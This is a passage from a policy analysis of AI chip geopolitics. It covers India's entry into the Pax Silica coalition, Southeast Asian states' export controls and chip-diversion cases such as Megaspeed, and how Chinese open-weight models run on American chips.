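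No Indian company makes advanced AI chips. *Build, Not Buy* (Bhandari 2026), an article from the think tank Carnegie India, describes progress at other stages of production. Micron's assembly plant in Gujarat and Tata's packaging plant in Assam are close to commercial production, and Tata has signed a memorandum with ASML for the country's first large chip factory, in Dholera. But that factory is designed for chips of 28 nanometers and larger, many generations behind Nvidia's. Indian developers have also built no frontier model. In February 2026, the start-up Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion parameters that is useful for Indian languages but much less capable than the leading American systems.

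India's computing power comes from American designs, mainly Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Google's own processors, according to Bhandari (2026) in *India Signs the Pax Silica*. In a later article, Bhandari criticizes Indian policy papers for nearly always treating computing power as something to buy. Buying makes sense for a country that needs chips now, but it leaves India vulnerable in the part of the AI supply chain that Washington controls most tightly.

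### From the second tier to a 50 percent tariff

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put India in its second tier, with the same basic cap as far smaller countries. The cap would soon have mattered. By late 2025 the Indian government's program had assembled about 38,000 processors. If all of them were H100s, they would have used

38,000 ÷ 49,900 ≈ 76 percent

of India's national allowance through 2027. This is only a rough comparison, because the pool contains several kinds of chip, and India could have sought a higher cap. Still, one modest public program could have used most of the basic allowance before any private Indian company bought a large cluster.

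The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, but relations then deteriorated over tariffs and Russian oil. In August the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on most Indian goods, then added another 25 percent because India was buying Russian oil. India refused to stop buying it immediately, and for almost six months its goods faced one of the highest tariff rates the United States imposed on any country. In this dispute India was hedging between the United States and Russia rather than between the United States and China.

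| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | American tariffs on most Indian goods reach 50 percent |
| December 2025 | Washington founds Pax Silica without India |
| January 2026 | The American ambassador announces that India will receive an invitation |
| February 6, 2026 | The two governments publish a trade framework |
| February 20, 2026 | India signs the Pax Silica declaration in New Delhi |
| November 2026 | India signs a second Pax Silica declaration; the trade agreement remains unsigned |

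India did not help found Pax Silica, even as an observer. Bhandari writes that commentators worried the country had missed a chance to shape chip supply chains, but that it signed sooner than expected after the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, promised an invitation. Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described the signature as another sign that India and the United States were repairing relations after a turbulent year.

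### The trade terms of February 2026

The framework set an 18 percent tariff on Indian goods, according to the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026). President Trump also scrapped the duty over India's imports of Russian oil, as Reuters (2026) reported, and said in his order that India had committed to stop them. India agreed to cut or remove tariffs on all American industrial goods and said it intended to buy $500 billion of American products over five years, including energy, aircraft and technology.

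Three clauses in the statement affect AI. The two countries would "significantly increase" trade in graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells, and in other data-center goods. India would end import licensing that delays or limits sales of American information technology, a complaint since 2023, when India began requiring authorizations for imported computers and servers. The two governments would also cooperate on export controls and investment screening to counter the "non-market policies of third parties," a phrase that usually refers to China.

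The clause on GPUs gives India less than it appears to, because it specifies no quantity and doesn't commit Washington to keeping its current licensing rules. Washington wasn't enforcing the Diffusion Rule, so Indian buyers could already import the chips, and the clause helps American sellers at least as much as it helps them. The clause on export controls could eventually place a greater burden on India, for example if Washington asked it to police the resale of servers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a Mumbai pharmaceutical company had shipped more than a thousand advanced AI servers to Russia.

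None of these terms was binding by mid-November. The US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind the framework on February 20, within hours of the Pax Silica ceremony. India's commerce secretary, Rajesh Agrawal, said in November that the text was nearly complete but that India could not sign until Washington had settled a new tariff system, according to the Daily Pioneer's *India, US to soon conclude negotiations on trade pact*. India wants to know how its rate will compare with its competitors' rates. Business Standard's *India-US deal may be inked after Washington settles its tariff framework* (2026) reports that Washington has assured India of an advantage. India is also waiting for the results of US investigations under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices.

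### American data centers and the government's processors

The largest American commitments came during the tariff dispute, not after it.

| Company | Announced | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2025 | $15 billion over five years | A gigawatt-scale AI site in Visakhapatnam, with the Indian companies AdaniConneX and Airtel |
| Microsoft | December 2025 | $17.5 billion over four years | Cloud and AI infrastructure, including data centers in Hyderabad, and training |
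| Amazon | December 2025 | $35 billion by 2030 | All its Indian businesses, including retail and logistics as well as cloud services |

These budgets cover several years, so most of the money had yet to be spent in late 2026. Amazon's figure also overstates what it will spend on computing. OpenAI has also agreed to rent 100 megawatts of capacity from the Tata group, with an option to expand to a gigawatt. The timing of the announcements is evidence of how valuable India's market is, because Google and Microsoft committed more than $30 billion while Indian exporters faced 50 percent tariffs and India was outside Pax Silica.

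The government's own effort is much smaller. Its AI mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion at the time), of which ₹4,568 crore was for computing, according to Bhandari. The program originally aimed for 10,000 processors and reached about 38,000 by subsidizing access to chips that private Indian companies own. Start-ups and universities can rent these chips for less than a dollar an hour.

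A one-gigawatt site, like the first phase planned in Abu Dhabi, could power about 500,000 GB300s. That is 13 times as many chips as the Indian government's pool contains, and each would be faster than most of those in the pool. If American companies carry out their plans, they will therefore operate much of India's AI computing power. India will get jobs, tax revenue and faster services, but the operators will still have to follow American law.

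In March 2026 Bhandari warned that Washington would have to assure partners that it would not arbitrarily withdraw technology they had adopted. Three months later Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its leading models. The order applied to users in India even though the country had joined Pax Silica in February.

### India's own quarrel with China

In April 2020, India began to require government approval for investment from countries that share a land border with it, a rule aimed mainly at Chinese takeovers during the pandemic. In June, 20 Indian soldiers died in a clash with Chinese troops in the Galwan Valley, on the disputed Himalayan border. Two weeks later India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat, citing sovereignty and security, and it went on to ban several hundred.

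India handled telecoms more quietly. Since June 2021, its operators have been allowed to connect new equipment only from sources that a government committee trusts. India never formally banned Huawei or ZTE, but it left both out of its 5G trials, and neither has a significant role in its 5G networks. Operators could keep older Chinese equipment. American officials welcomed the result, which resembled what Washington was demanding of other governments at the time, but India's restrictions came after a battle on its border. Bhandari expects any Indian limit on Chinese companies in AI to follow the same pattern and not to come "at the behest of Washington."

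Relations with Beijing have since improved. The two countries agreed on border patrols in October 2024. Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited China in August 2025, for the first time in seven years and days after the American tariffs reached 50 percent. Direct flights resumed that October. In March 2026 India relaxed its investment rule for small Chinese shareholdings and promised faster decisions in some areas of electronics manufacturing, but TikTok remained banned.

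India's relations with China were already improving before the American tariffs, so American pressure did not cause the thaw, though it gave Modi a reason to publicize it. India also needs Chinese goods. Its trade deficit with China was about $99 billion in the year to March 2025, much of it in electronics and machinery. Bhandari thinks Indian companies building AI systems may choose cheap Chinese hardware even where their government would prefer Indian suppliers. He adds that American export controls have limited this competition, because Chinese manufacturers are short of chips and must serve their own market first.

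### DeepSeek on Indian servers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a much lower price. India's finance ministry responded on January 29 by telling its staff not to use AI tools on office computers and devices, because the tools could expose confidential documents. The next day Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, said that India would soon host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers.

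The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The finance ministry's order named ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek, so its concern was that staff would send government data to any outside company. Running DeepSeek's downloaded weights in India addresses that concern because users' questions never reach the company. The model could still give answers shaped by Chinese censorship or write insecure code. Neither ministry applied the reasoning behind the TikTok ban, which treated Chinese ownership as enough to exclude a product.

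India does not appear to have adopted a national rule on Chinese models since then. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely mostly on existing laws and voluntary measures and do not exclude models by country of origin. A government-hosted version of DeepSeek has not become prominent. Krutrim, an Indian AI start-up, put DeepSeek's models on its own cloud within days of Vaishnaw's remarks, with little need for the government to provide them. Official support has gone instead to Indian developers such as Sarvam. In practice, India shuts out Chinese consumer apps and network suppliers, funds its own models and lets companies choose among foreign ones.

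### Outside WAICO, further into Pax Silica

India did not join WAICO when 29 countries founded it in July 2026. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, suggests that India stayed out because of security concerns and geopolitical alignment, and warns that the country could lose influence over international rules for AI. These reasons are the writer's inferences, not an official explanation.

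India's decision not to join WAICO can be explained without American pressure. Pakistan, India's main rival, was among the founders, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). India also wants to speak for developing countries on AI, which is partly why it hosted the February summit, and it had another forum with China as host of the 2026 BRICS summit. India is the second-largest shareholder in the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, so it does not avoid Chinese-led bodies on principle. But that bank lends India money, while WAICO had much less to offer a country with its own AI program.

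India moved closer to Washington in November 2026, when it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine other countries, including Japan, South Korea and the UAE (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The signatories promised to protect sensitive AI technologies and supply chains through five working groups, but the text imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). China's official Science and Technology Daily called the group an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). Beijing is not known to have punished India for either signature.

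### Whether size or tariffs brought India in

India may have joined Pax Silica because its size let it do so late and on its own terms. It signed at its own summit, with no published demand about Chinese suppliers. At the ceremony, Gor praised India's determination to chart its "own course," according to Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the senior White House official at the summit, urged governments to adopt American AI while pursuing "strategic autonomy," the term Indian governments have long used for their refusal to join alliances.

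The chip rule of November 2026 is better evidence than these compliments. webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule extended the licence requirement to Malaysia and four other countries because of the risk of diversion. It did not add India, despite the reported server shipments to Russia. An Indian company can therefore import Nvidia chips as freely as Google's Indian subsidiary can. India must still observe the worldwide limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, but this should affect it little because it has few such customers.

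But India was late because Washington left it out in December, and nothing suggests that India had turned down an earlier invitation. The tariff dispute is a likely reason for the omission. If so, the dispute had to be settled before India could join, but the settlement wasn't necessarily why India joined.

The case that pressure led India to sign rests mainly on timing. India signed two weeks after a framework that cut the American tariff on its goods from 50 to 18 percent, and the framework mentions GPUs and export controls. The White House later credited "tariffs as leverage" for a list of trade agreements that included India's, according to IANS's *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump* (2026). That list is weak evidence of why India signed, because it appeared the day before the midterm elections and counted a trade deal that India had not signed.

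The Supreme Court removed the tariffs on the day India joined, yet India stayed in Pax Silica and signed the second declaration nine months later, which weakens the case further. The threat of new tariffs under Section 301 may have encouraged it to keep cooperating. Chip access is an even less convincing motive, because India faced no enforced limit in February 2026. Still, officials who remembered the second tier had reason to want protection against another one.

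American pressure probably did win concessions on oil and market access, where India had resisted and Washington made its demands in public. In AI, India already had an interest in siding with the United States, and it gave up little by joining Pax Silica. India has also received little from the coalition so far. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* finds few tangible outcomes for any member and mentions India only as part of a later phase of a project to modernize ports and customs.

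India's experience is hard for smaller states to copy. India gave up Chinese apps and 5G equipment for its own reasons, before Washington was offering chips in return, and American companies wanted its customers enough to invest during a trade war. India can decide for itself to refuse Huawei, host DeepSeek and stay out of WAICO, but it has no substitute for Nvidia if Washington brings back a cap on chip exports.

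## Whether smaller trading states can keep both suppliers: Southeast Asia

Most Southeast Asian governments have welcomed data centers, cloud services and AI partnerships from both American and Chinese companies, and neither Washington nor Beijing has made them expel the other's companies. Washington has instead judged them by how well they keep Nvidia chips from Chinese users. In November 2026 it began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. American officials had more reason to press these governments than India's, because Chinese companies had come to rent much of their foreign computing power in Southeast Asia. Pressing them also risked less, because none of the four countries has a market as large as India's.

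### American and Chinese tenants in Malaysia

Malaysia's data-center boom began with a shortage in Singapore, which stopped approving new sites in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity. Singapore resumed approvals on strict terms in 2022, but by then developers had turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle have since announced investments of at least $2 billion each in Malaysia. ByteDance became one of Johor's largest tenants, and the Chinese operator GDS built some of the state's first big sites.

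Malaysia's data center industry has attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about $30 billion, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The United States was the largest foreign investor in that period, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with about 38 billion each.

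Much of Malaysia's planned data center capacity is not yet in use. In early November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, counted 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of 23,500 megawatts, more than the peak demand of all Peninsular Malaysia in 2024. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that only 55 of them were operating. A former project manager in Shanghai told Mustaffa that operators may have reserved large amounts of power early to lock in the price, with half of it meant for Chinese clients.

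Before 2025 Malaysia gave up little by hosting both American and Chinese data center tenants, since neither Washington nor Beijing objected much, so it was trading with both rather than hedging between them.

### The Huawei system that lasted a day

On May 19, 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said the country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend AI servers on a national scale. Taipei Times (2025) reported a plan for 3,000 units by 2026, along with a model from DeepSeek. Washington had warned about Ascend chips six days earlier. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, used the announcement to argue that the administration had eased the Biden-era chip rules "just in time," according to Malay Mail (2025).

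Malaysian officials withdrew Teo's remarks within a day and gave no reason. The trade ministry then described the project as a private venture between Huawei and a local company, Skyvast, with no agreement between governments, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none.

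American pressure is the obvious explanation for how quickly Malaysia retreated, though no threat is on record. Teo may also have presented a company's sales plan as national policy, which Huawei's denial would support. The plan Malaysia disowned was small. If the 3,000 units were single chips, they would have equaled about 6 percent of the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the country, and each would have been slower than an H100. Malaysia kept its larger ties with Huawei, including the company's role in the country's second 5G network, which the operator U Mobile is building with equipment from Huawei and ZTE.

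### A permit for chips that leave Malaysia

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister at the time, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. On July 4 Bloomberg reported that American officials had drafted a rule requiring licences for AI chips sent to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia introduced its own control on July 14. The order of events suggests that the threat of American licensing determined when Malaysia acted.

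Anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moves them through the country, now needs a permit under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The ministry imposed this requirement under the act's "catch-all" section, which covers goods not on the official control list. That section also requires a company that knows or suspects an item will be put to a restricted use to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025).

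The catch-all section is meant to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, so it is an awkward fit for commercial AI servers. But it let Malaysia present the control as part of its own obligations. In its July 2026 notification to the World Trade Organization, Malaysia cited the security exceptions in trade law and a UN Security Council resolution on such weapons, according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026).

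The permit rule also spared Malaysia's most valuable business with Chinese companies, which was renting them computing power. The rule applies to chips that leave the country or pass through it, so a Chinese company that rented computing power in Johor needed no Malaysian permit. American rules did not clearly forbid the practice either. Malaysia therefore acted against smuggling without giving up the rental income. The United States did not impose its licence requirement for another sixteen months. The permit rule may have helped to delay it, though the Trump administration was also trying to sell more American technology abroad in that period.

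### The trade agreement's clause on American restrictions

In October 2025 President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur that set a 19 percent American tariff on most Malaysian goods and exempted many others. If the United States restricted imports from a third country to protect its own economic or national security and notified Malaysia, Malaysia would adopt a measure of equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for one. The agreement also provided for cooperation on export controls.

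Malaysian ministers told critics that the clause applied only to concerns both countries shared, which would let Malaysia judge each case for itself. In November 2025, China's commerce ministry still said it had "grave concerns" about parts of the agreement.

As of mid-July 2026 the clause had no legal force, because Malaysia had not ratified the agreement. Johari said the government would assess the agreement and consult MPs before deciding whether to ratify it (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). Five opposition MPs had already challenged it in court, and the government had asked the court to dismiss their case (The Star, *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal*, 2026).

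Malaysia also has less reason to ratify the agreement than it had to sign it. The US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind the deal in February 2026. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026), the tariffs that replaced them in July set Malaysia's rate at 10 percent, well below the 19 percent it had accepted. The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) reports that trade with the United States grew 10.1 percent in the first four months of 2026 without the agreement. Washington could still threaten higher tariffs on semiconductors, which are among Malaysia's main exports.

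The permit rule has therefore constrained Malaysia more than the broader clause has. Malaysia introduced the rule without a treaty, and no vote was required.

### Megaspeed and the rule of November 2026

The Megaspeed scandal brought Malaysia's rental business to Washington's attention. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL.

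On November 12, 2026, Johari said Malaysia was considering a law to let the government monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). The next day, bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). Washington did not publish a rule until November 16, just as President Trump left for the Philippines and China (The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia*, 2026).

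The worldwide limit on serving Chinese customers matters more to Johor than the new licence for Malaysia itself. A GB300 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 59,900, so the limit of 12 million TPP comes to only

12,000,000 ÷ 59,900 ≈ 200 chips,

which draw roughly 0.4 megawatts. A data center of even modest size that trains models for Chinese companies will exceed it. Morrison Foerster notes that the duty also applies when an operator takes on Chinese customers after importing the chips, even if it had no part in the original sale. The exemption for recommendation systems protects some of the work that ByteDance and online retailers do in Malaysia.

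The former project manager in Shanghai expected that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen." Like the bankers' estimate, this is an informed guess. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out. Projects with American tenants should be least affected, because American companies can import chips without a licence.

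Malaysia's government did not contest the rule, and Johari said on November 18 that operators should comply. Days later Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, and Malaysia's investment agency promised to advise every data center not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. The advice went beyond the American listing, which mainly restricts the supply of American goods and technology. The listing also shows how hard ownership is to trace. It placed three of the companies in Malaysia, but the ministry said one of them, PT Megaspeed International, did not operate there. According to Tan, that company is Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

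By December 1, sixteen months after the permit rule, Malaysia was asking Washington for the names of companies that import advanced Nvidia chips. Johari said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

### Why policing chips is a way of taking sides

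Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, an essay by Gerald Mako, distinguishes choosing between American and Chinese technology from preventing the illegal diversion of American chips. A government can postpone choosing by buying from both powers, but it cannot postpone enforcement this way, because American law still applies to an Nvidia chip after it arrives in Johor or Bangkok. American officials cannot search a foreign warehouse or arrest a foreign trader by themselves, so they depend on the host government to share customs records, inspect sites and prosecute.

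Each of those acts helps the United States and hurts a Chinese customer. China makes no similar request about Huawei's chips, which it has little reason to keep out of foreign hands. A state that treats the two powers' companies identically in every other respect will still use police time to enforce American rules. If it refuses to enforce them, Washington will regard it as helping China. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said it may penalize countries that "tolerate evasion," and the November rule lets the commerce secretary add countries to the licence requirement after consulting other officials.

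Chips can leak because officials look away or because they cannot keep up, and the evidence rarely shows that a government chose to tolerate the leaks. Mako thinks the main constraint in much of the region is capacity. Chinese technology companies often own their foreign subsidiaries through several layers of holding companies in places that disclose little, and the structures change. A regulator must trace these layers to learn whether a tenant has a Chinese parent. Malaysia's request for names fits this explanation, though a government that earns a lot from data centers also has little incentive to compile the records.

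Governments have their own reasons to stop chip smuggling. It usually involves deceiving a supplier, which is a crime almost everywhere, and a trading hub loses business if foreign companies stop trusting its paperwork. Cooperation with Washington is therefore weaker evidence of political alignment than it may seem. A government shows alignment more clearly when it goes further than its own law requires, as Malaysia did when it advised data centers to shut out companies that no Malaysian court had convicted.

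Malaysia and Singapore have also gained little so far from enforcing the rules well, because their companies need a licence either way.

### Singapore

Singapore had the best record to offer, with strict export controls and an experienced customs service already in place. In December 2025 it became one of the seven founding signatories of the Pax Silica declaration, though its digital ministry stressed that the declaration was non-binding (MDDI, 2025).

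Nvidia attributed about 18 percent of its revenue in the year to January 2025 to customers billed in Singapore. Singapore's government said that less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue came from products delivered there, because multinational companies often pay centrally for equipment they install elsewhere. Billing figures are therefore poor evidence of smuggling, but they drew the attention of American lawmakers.

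In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers, worth about $390 million, had gone to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Singapore does not generally enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but the government has said it will not let companies use Singapore to evade them. Charging the men under its ordinary fraud law let Singapore help Washington without adopting American law.

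Despite this, the November list included Singapore. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that the government was reviewing the rule. Mako had argued before the rule that Singapore was in a much stronger position than its neighbors, but Singaporean companies now face the same licence requirement as Malaysian ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that lawmakers are examining whether officials in Washington mishandled the Megaspeed affair, and that House Democrats have asked for records of the Singapore investigation.

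Singapore has also kept ties with China. It has expressed interest in WAICO, it hosts the regional offices of many Chinese technology companies, and its national SEA-LION language models draw partly on Chinese open-weight models.

### Indonesia and Vietnam

Indonesia joined BRICS in 2025 and became a founding member of WAICO in July 2026, but its AI hardware is American. In 2024, Nvidia and the telecom company Indosat announced a $200 million AI center in Central Java, and Microsoft promised $1.7 billion for cloud and AI services. In a 2025 trade framework with Washington, Indonesia also agreed to cooperate on export controls.

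These choices didn't conflict until Washington began to ask who was using the chips. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that a Shanghai AI company had arranged to use about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indosat data center in Jakarta. The new rule would require a licence for an arrangement of that size, because 2,300 Blackwell chips far exceed the limit for Chinese customers. Indonesia's nickel gives it some leverage over both powers, but Chinese companies control most of the country's refining, so Indonesia can't easily offer the metal to Washington as a reward.

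Vietnam signed WAICO's founding agreement on July 31, 2026. Its chargé d'affaires in Beijing signed, while Brunei sent a minister, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The signatory's low rank suits a government that disputes parts of the South China Sea with Beijing and rarely wants to look close to it, though it may only reflect a vacant ambassador's post or a scheduling conflict.

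The United States began requiring licences for chip exports to Vietnam in 2023, earlier than for its neighbors, and Vietnam has repeatedly asked Washington to relax its controls on high technology. The Vietnamese government said in February 2026 that President Trump had promised to help. Despite the controls, Vietnam has found American partners. The technology company FPT announced a $200 million AI data center with Nvidia in 2024, and Nvidia agreed that December to open a research center in the country. Vietnamese operators long avoided Huawei in their 5G networks, but Reuters reported in 2025 that Huawei and ZTE had won several smaller contracts after the United States announced high tariffs on Vietnamese goods. The contracts were worth tens of millions of dollars, and tariffs may not have been the only reason for them.

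### The Philippines and Thailand

The Philippines and Thailand are both American treaty allies, but their positions on AI chips differ widely. The Philippines has clashed repeatedly with Chinese vessels in the South China Sea and has joined Pax Silica. It is also the only one of the region's larger economies not covered by either the 2023 or the 2026 licence requirement.

The Philippines' exemption from the licence requirement has more to do with the size of its data center industry than with loyalty to the United States, since Singapore also belongs to Pax Silica and needs licences. The Philippines has far fewer large data centers than Malaysia or Singapore, so it offers Chinese customers little to rent. If developers that avoid Johor build in the Philippines instead, the commerce secretary can add the country to the list. The Philippines has also kept commercial ties with China. China Telecom,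 a state company, took a 40 percent stake in DITO, the mobile operator that entered the market in 2021.

Thailand has courted both American and Chinese technology companies. Amazon has promised $5 billion and Google $1 billion for Thai data centers, TikTok has announced even larger plans, and Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent all run cloud services in the country. In May 2026, according to Mako, American authorities publicly flagged a Bangkok company for allegedly helping to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers with Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The company had links to Thailand's national AI program, so the allegation also embarrassed the government.

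Mako considers Thailand more exposed than Malaysia, which had introduced its permit rule ten months earlier. But six months after the Thai case, Washington imposed the same licence requirement on both countries. Thailand has been a US ally since the 1950s, yet it got no easier terms than Malaysia, which is not an ally.

### Which power the region's elites would choose

The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks Southeast Asian professionals every year whether the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) should choose the United States or China if it had to align with one. The United States led with 53.6 percent in 2020, 61.5 percent in 2021, 57.0 percent in 2022 and 61.1 percent in 2023. China moved ahead in 2024 with 50.5 percent. The United States retook the lead in 2025 with 52.3 percent, and China regained it in 2026 with 52.0 percent.

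The latest edition of *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,008 people from all eleven ASEAN countries online between January 5 and February 20, 2026.

| | Respondents in 2026 | Chose China, 2025 | Chose China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 236 | 72.2% | 80.1% |
| Malaysia | about 195 | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Singapore | 246 | 47.1% | 66.3% |
| Thailand | about 170 | 55.6% | 55.0% |
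| Vietnam | about 185 | 26.5% | 40.8% |
| Philippines | 211 | 13.6% | 23.2% |
| All ASEAN, equal weight per country | 2,008 | 47.7% | 52.0% |

The survey covers elites rather than the public, as Joshua Kurlantzick of the Council on Foreign Relations points out. Respondents work in business, government, research, the media and international organizations, and the institute selected them for their background and knowledge of ASEAN. Without a random sample, nobody can calculate a proper margin of error. Each country has equal weight in the average, so about 67 people from Timor-Leste, which was first included in 2026, count as much as 236 Indonesians. Leaving Timor-Leste out lowers China's share from 52.0 to 51.4 percent, which still puts China first.

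The survey's swing toward China was a few points around one half, too small to show much. Analysts cited in Nation Thailand's *ASEAN survey finds China overtaking US as strategic partner* (2026) cautioned against reading it as a turn to Beijing. Respondents trusted the United States slightly more than China, by 44.0 to 39.8 percent, and 55.2 percent thought the best response to pressure from both was a stronger and more united ASEAN. Lin and Martinus (2026) interpret the results as a wish to keep every option open.

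Singapore's 19-point rise is too large to dismiss so easily. *When Singapore starts to worry about Washington* attributes the unease there to the United States seeming less predictable on trade and less committed to international rules. The survey closed eight days before the war with Iran began and months before Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, so neither event can explain the rise.

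The survey answers are a poor guide to what governments do about AI. Singapore's respondents moved sharply toward China within weeks of their government signing the Pax Silica declaration. Most Malaysian respondents chose China while their government was licensing the movement of American chips. Most Vietnamese respondents chose the United States months before Vietnam signed WAICO's agreement. The question concerned ASEAN as a whole and did not mention technology.

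### What each state conceded and kept

| State | Conceded to Washington on AI | Kept with China | American licence for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Permits for chips leaving the country; advice to shut out blacklisted companies | Chinese tenants and investors; Huawei and ZTE in 5G | From November 2026 |
| Singapore | Pax Silica signature; fraud charges; joint work on Megaspeed | Chinese companies' regional offices; interest in WAICO | From November 2026 |
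| Indonesia | Promise to cooperate on export controls | WAICO membership; Chinese nickel refining | From November 2026 |
| Thailand | No known equivalent of Malaysia's permit rule | Chinese cloud companies | From November 2026 |
| Vietnam | No known concession on chips | WAICO signature; some Chinese 5G equipment | Under the 2023 rules |
| Philippines | Pax Silica signature | China Telecom's stake in a mobile operator | None |

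The concessions in the table vary far more than the American treatment. Singapore and Thailand ended up with the same licence requirement, although Singapore had helped found Pax Silica and prosecuted suspected fraud, while Thailand had done much less. Washington appears to have treated these countries according to how many chips they host and how likely those chips are to be diverted, with little regard for their diplomacy. This weakens the exclusivity view, since turning away from China would not by itself have spared a state with many data centers, and also the leverage view, since courting both powers did not win easier terms.

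The layered view fits phone networks, cloud services and investment, where all six states still deal with both sides, but it doesn't fit advanced chips. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, and the large AI projects in the other five countries use Nvidia's. These states never had two suppliers of advanced chips to keep. China was mostly a customer in that market, renting American chips in Johor and Jakarta, and the November rule lets Washington decide how much of that renting can continue.

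## Whether buying American chips leads to using American models

Buying American chips has not committed middle powers to American models. Nvidia's processors run Alibaba's Qwen as readily as Google's Gemma, and state-backed developers in Singapore, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have released models built on Chinese weights. American companies still dominate browser-based chatbots, while Chinese companies lead in models that programmers download and adapt.

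### How a Chinese model runs on an American chip

Developers usually get open-weight models from Hugging Face, an American website where anyone can download them. They load the weights onto their own servers, where free software turns the model's calculations into instructions for the chip. The servers can then answer questions without contacting the company that made the model. Developers can also train the model further on their own text (fine-tuning) and publish the result as a new model, called a derivative.

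The hardware needed to hold a model is small beside the chip orders in the Gulf. Humain's newest model has 428 billion parameters, which take up 428 gigabytes if each one occupies a byte. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory:

428 ÷ 288 ≈ 1.5.

Two chips can therefore hold the whole model. Serving many users at once takes far more chips, but none of them has to come from China.

A developer that instead sells access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, can refuse service at any time. Chinese companies also sell access this way. People who use DeepSeek's app depend on the company's servers, but a business can avoid that dependence by running DeepSeek's weights on its own machines.

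Users can still have ties to a model's developer after they download the model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, requires companies that serve its Kimi K3 model and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate with it, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026). Users also rely on the developer for the next version.

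### What the adoption figures count

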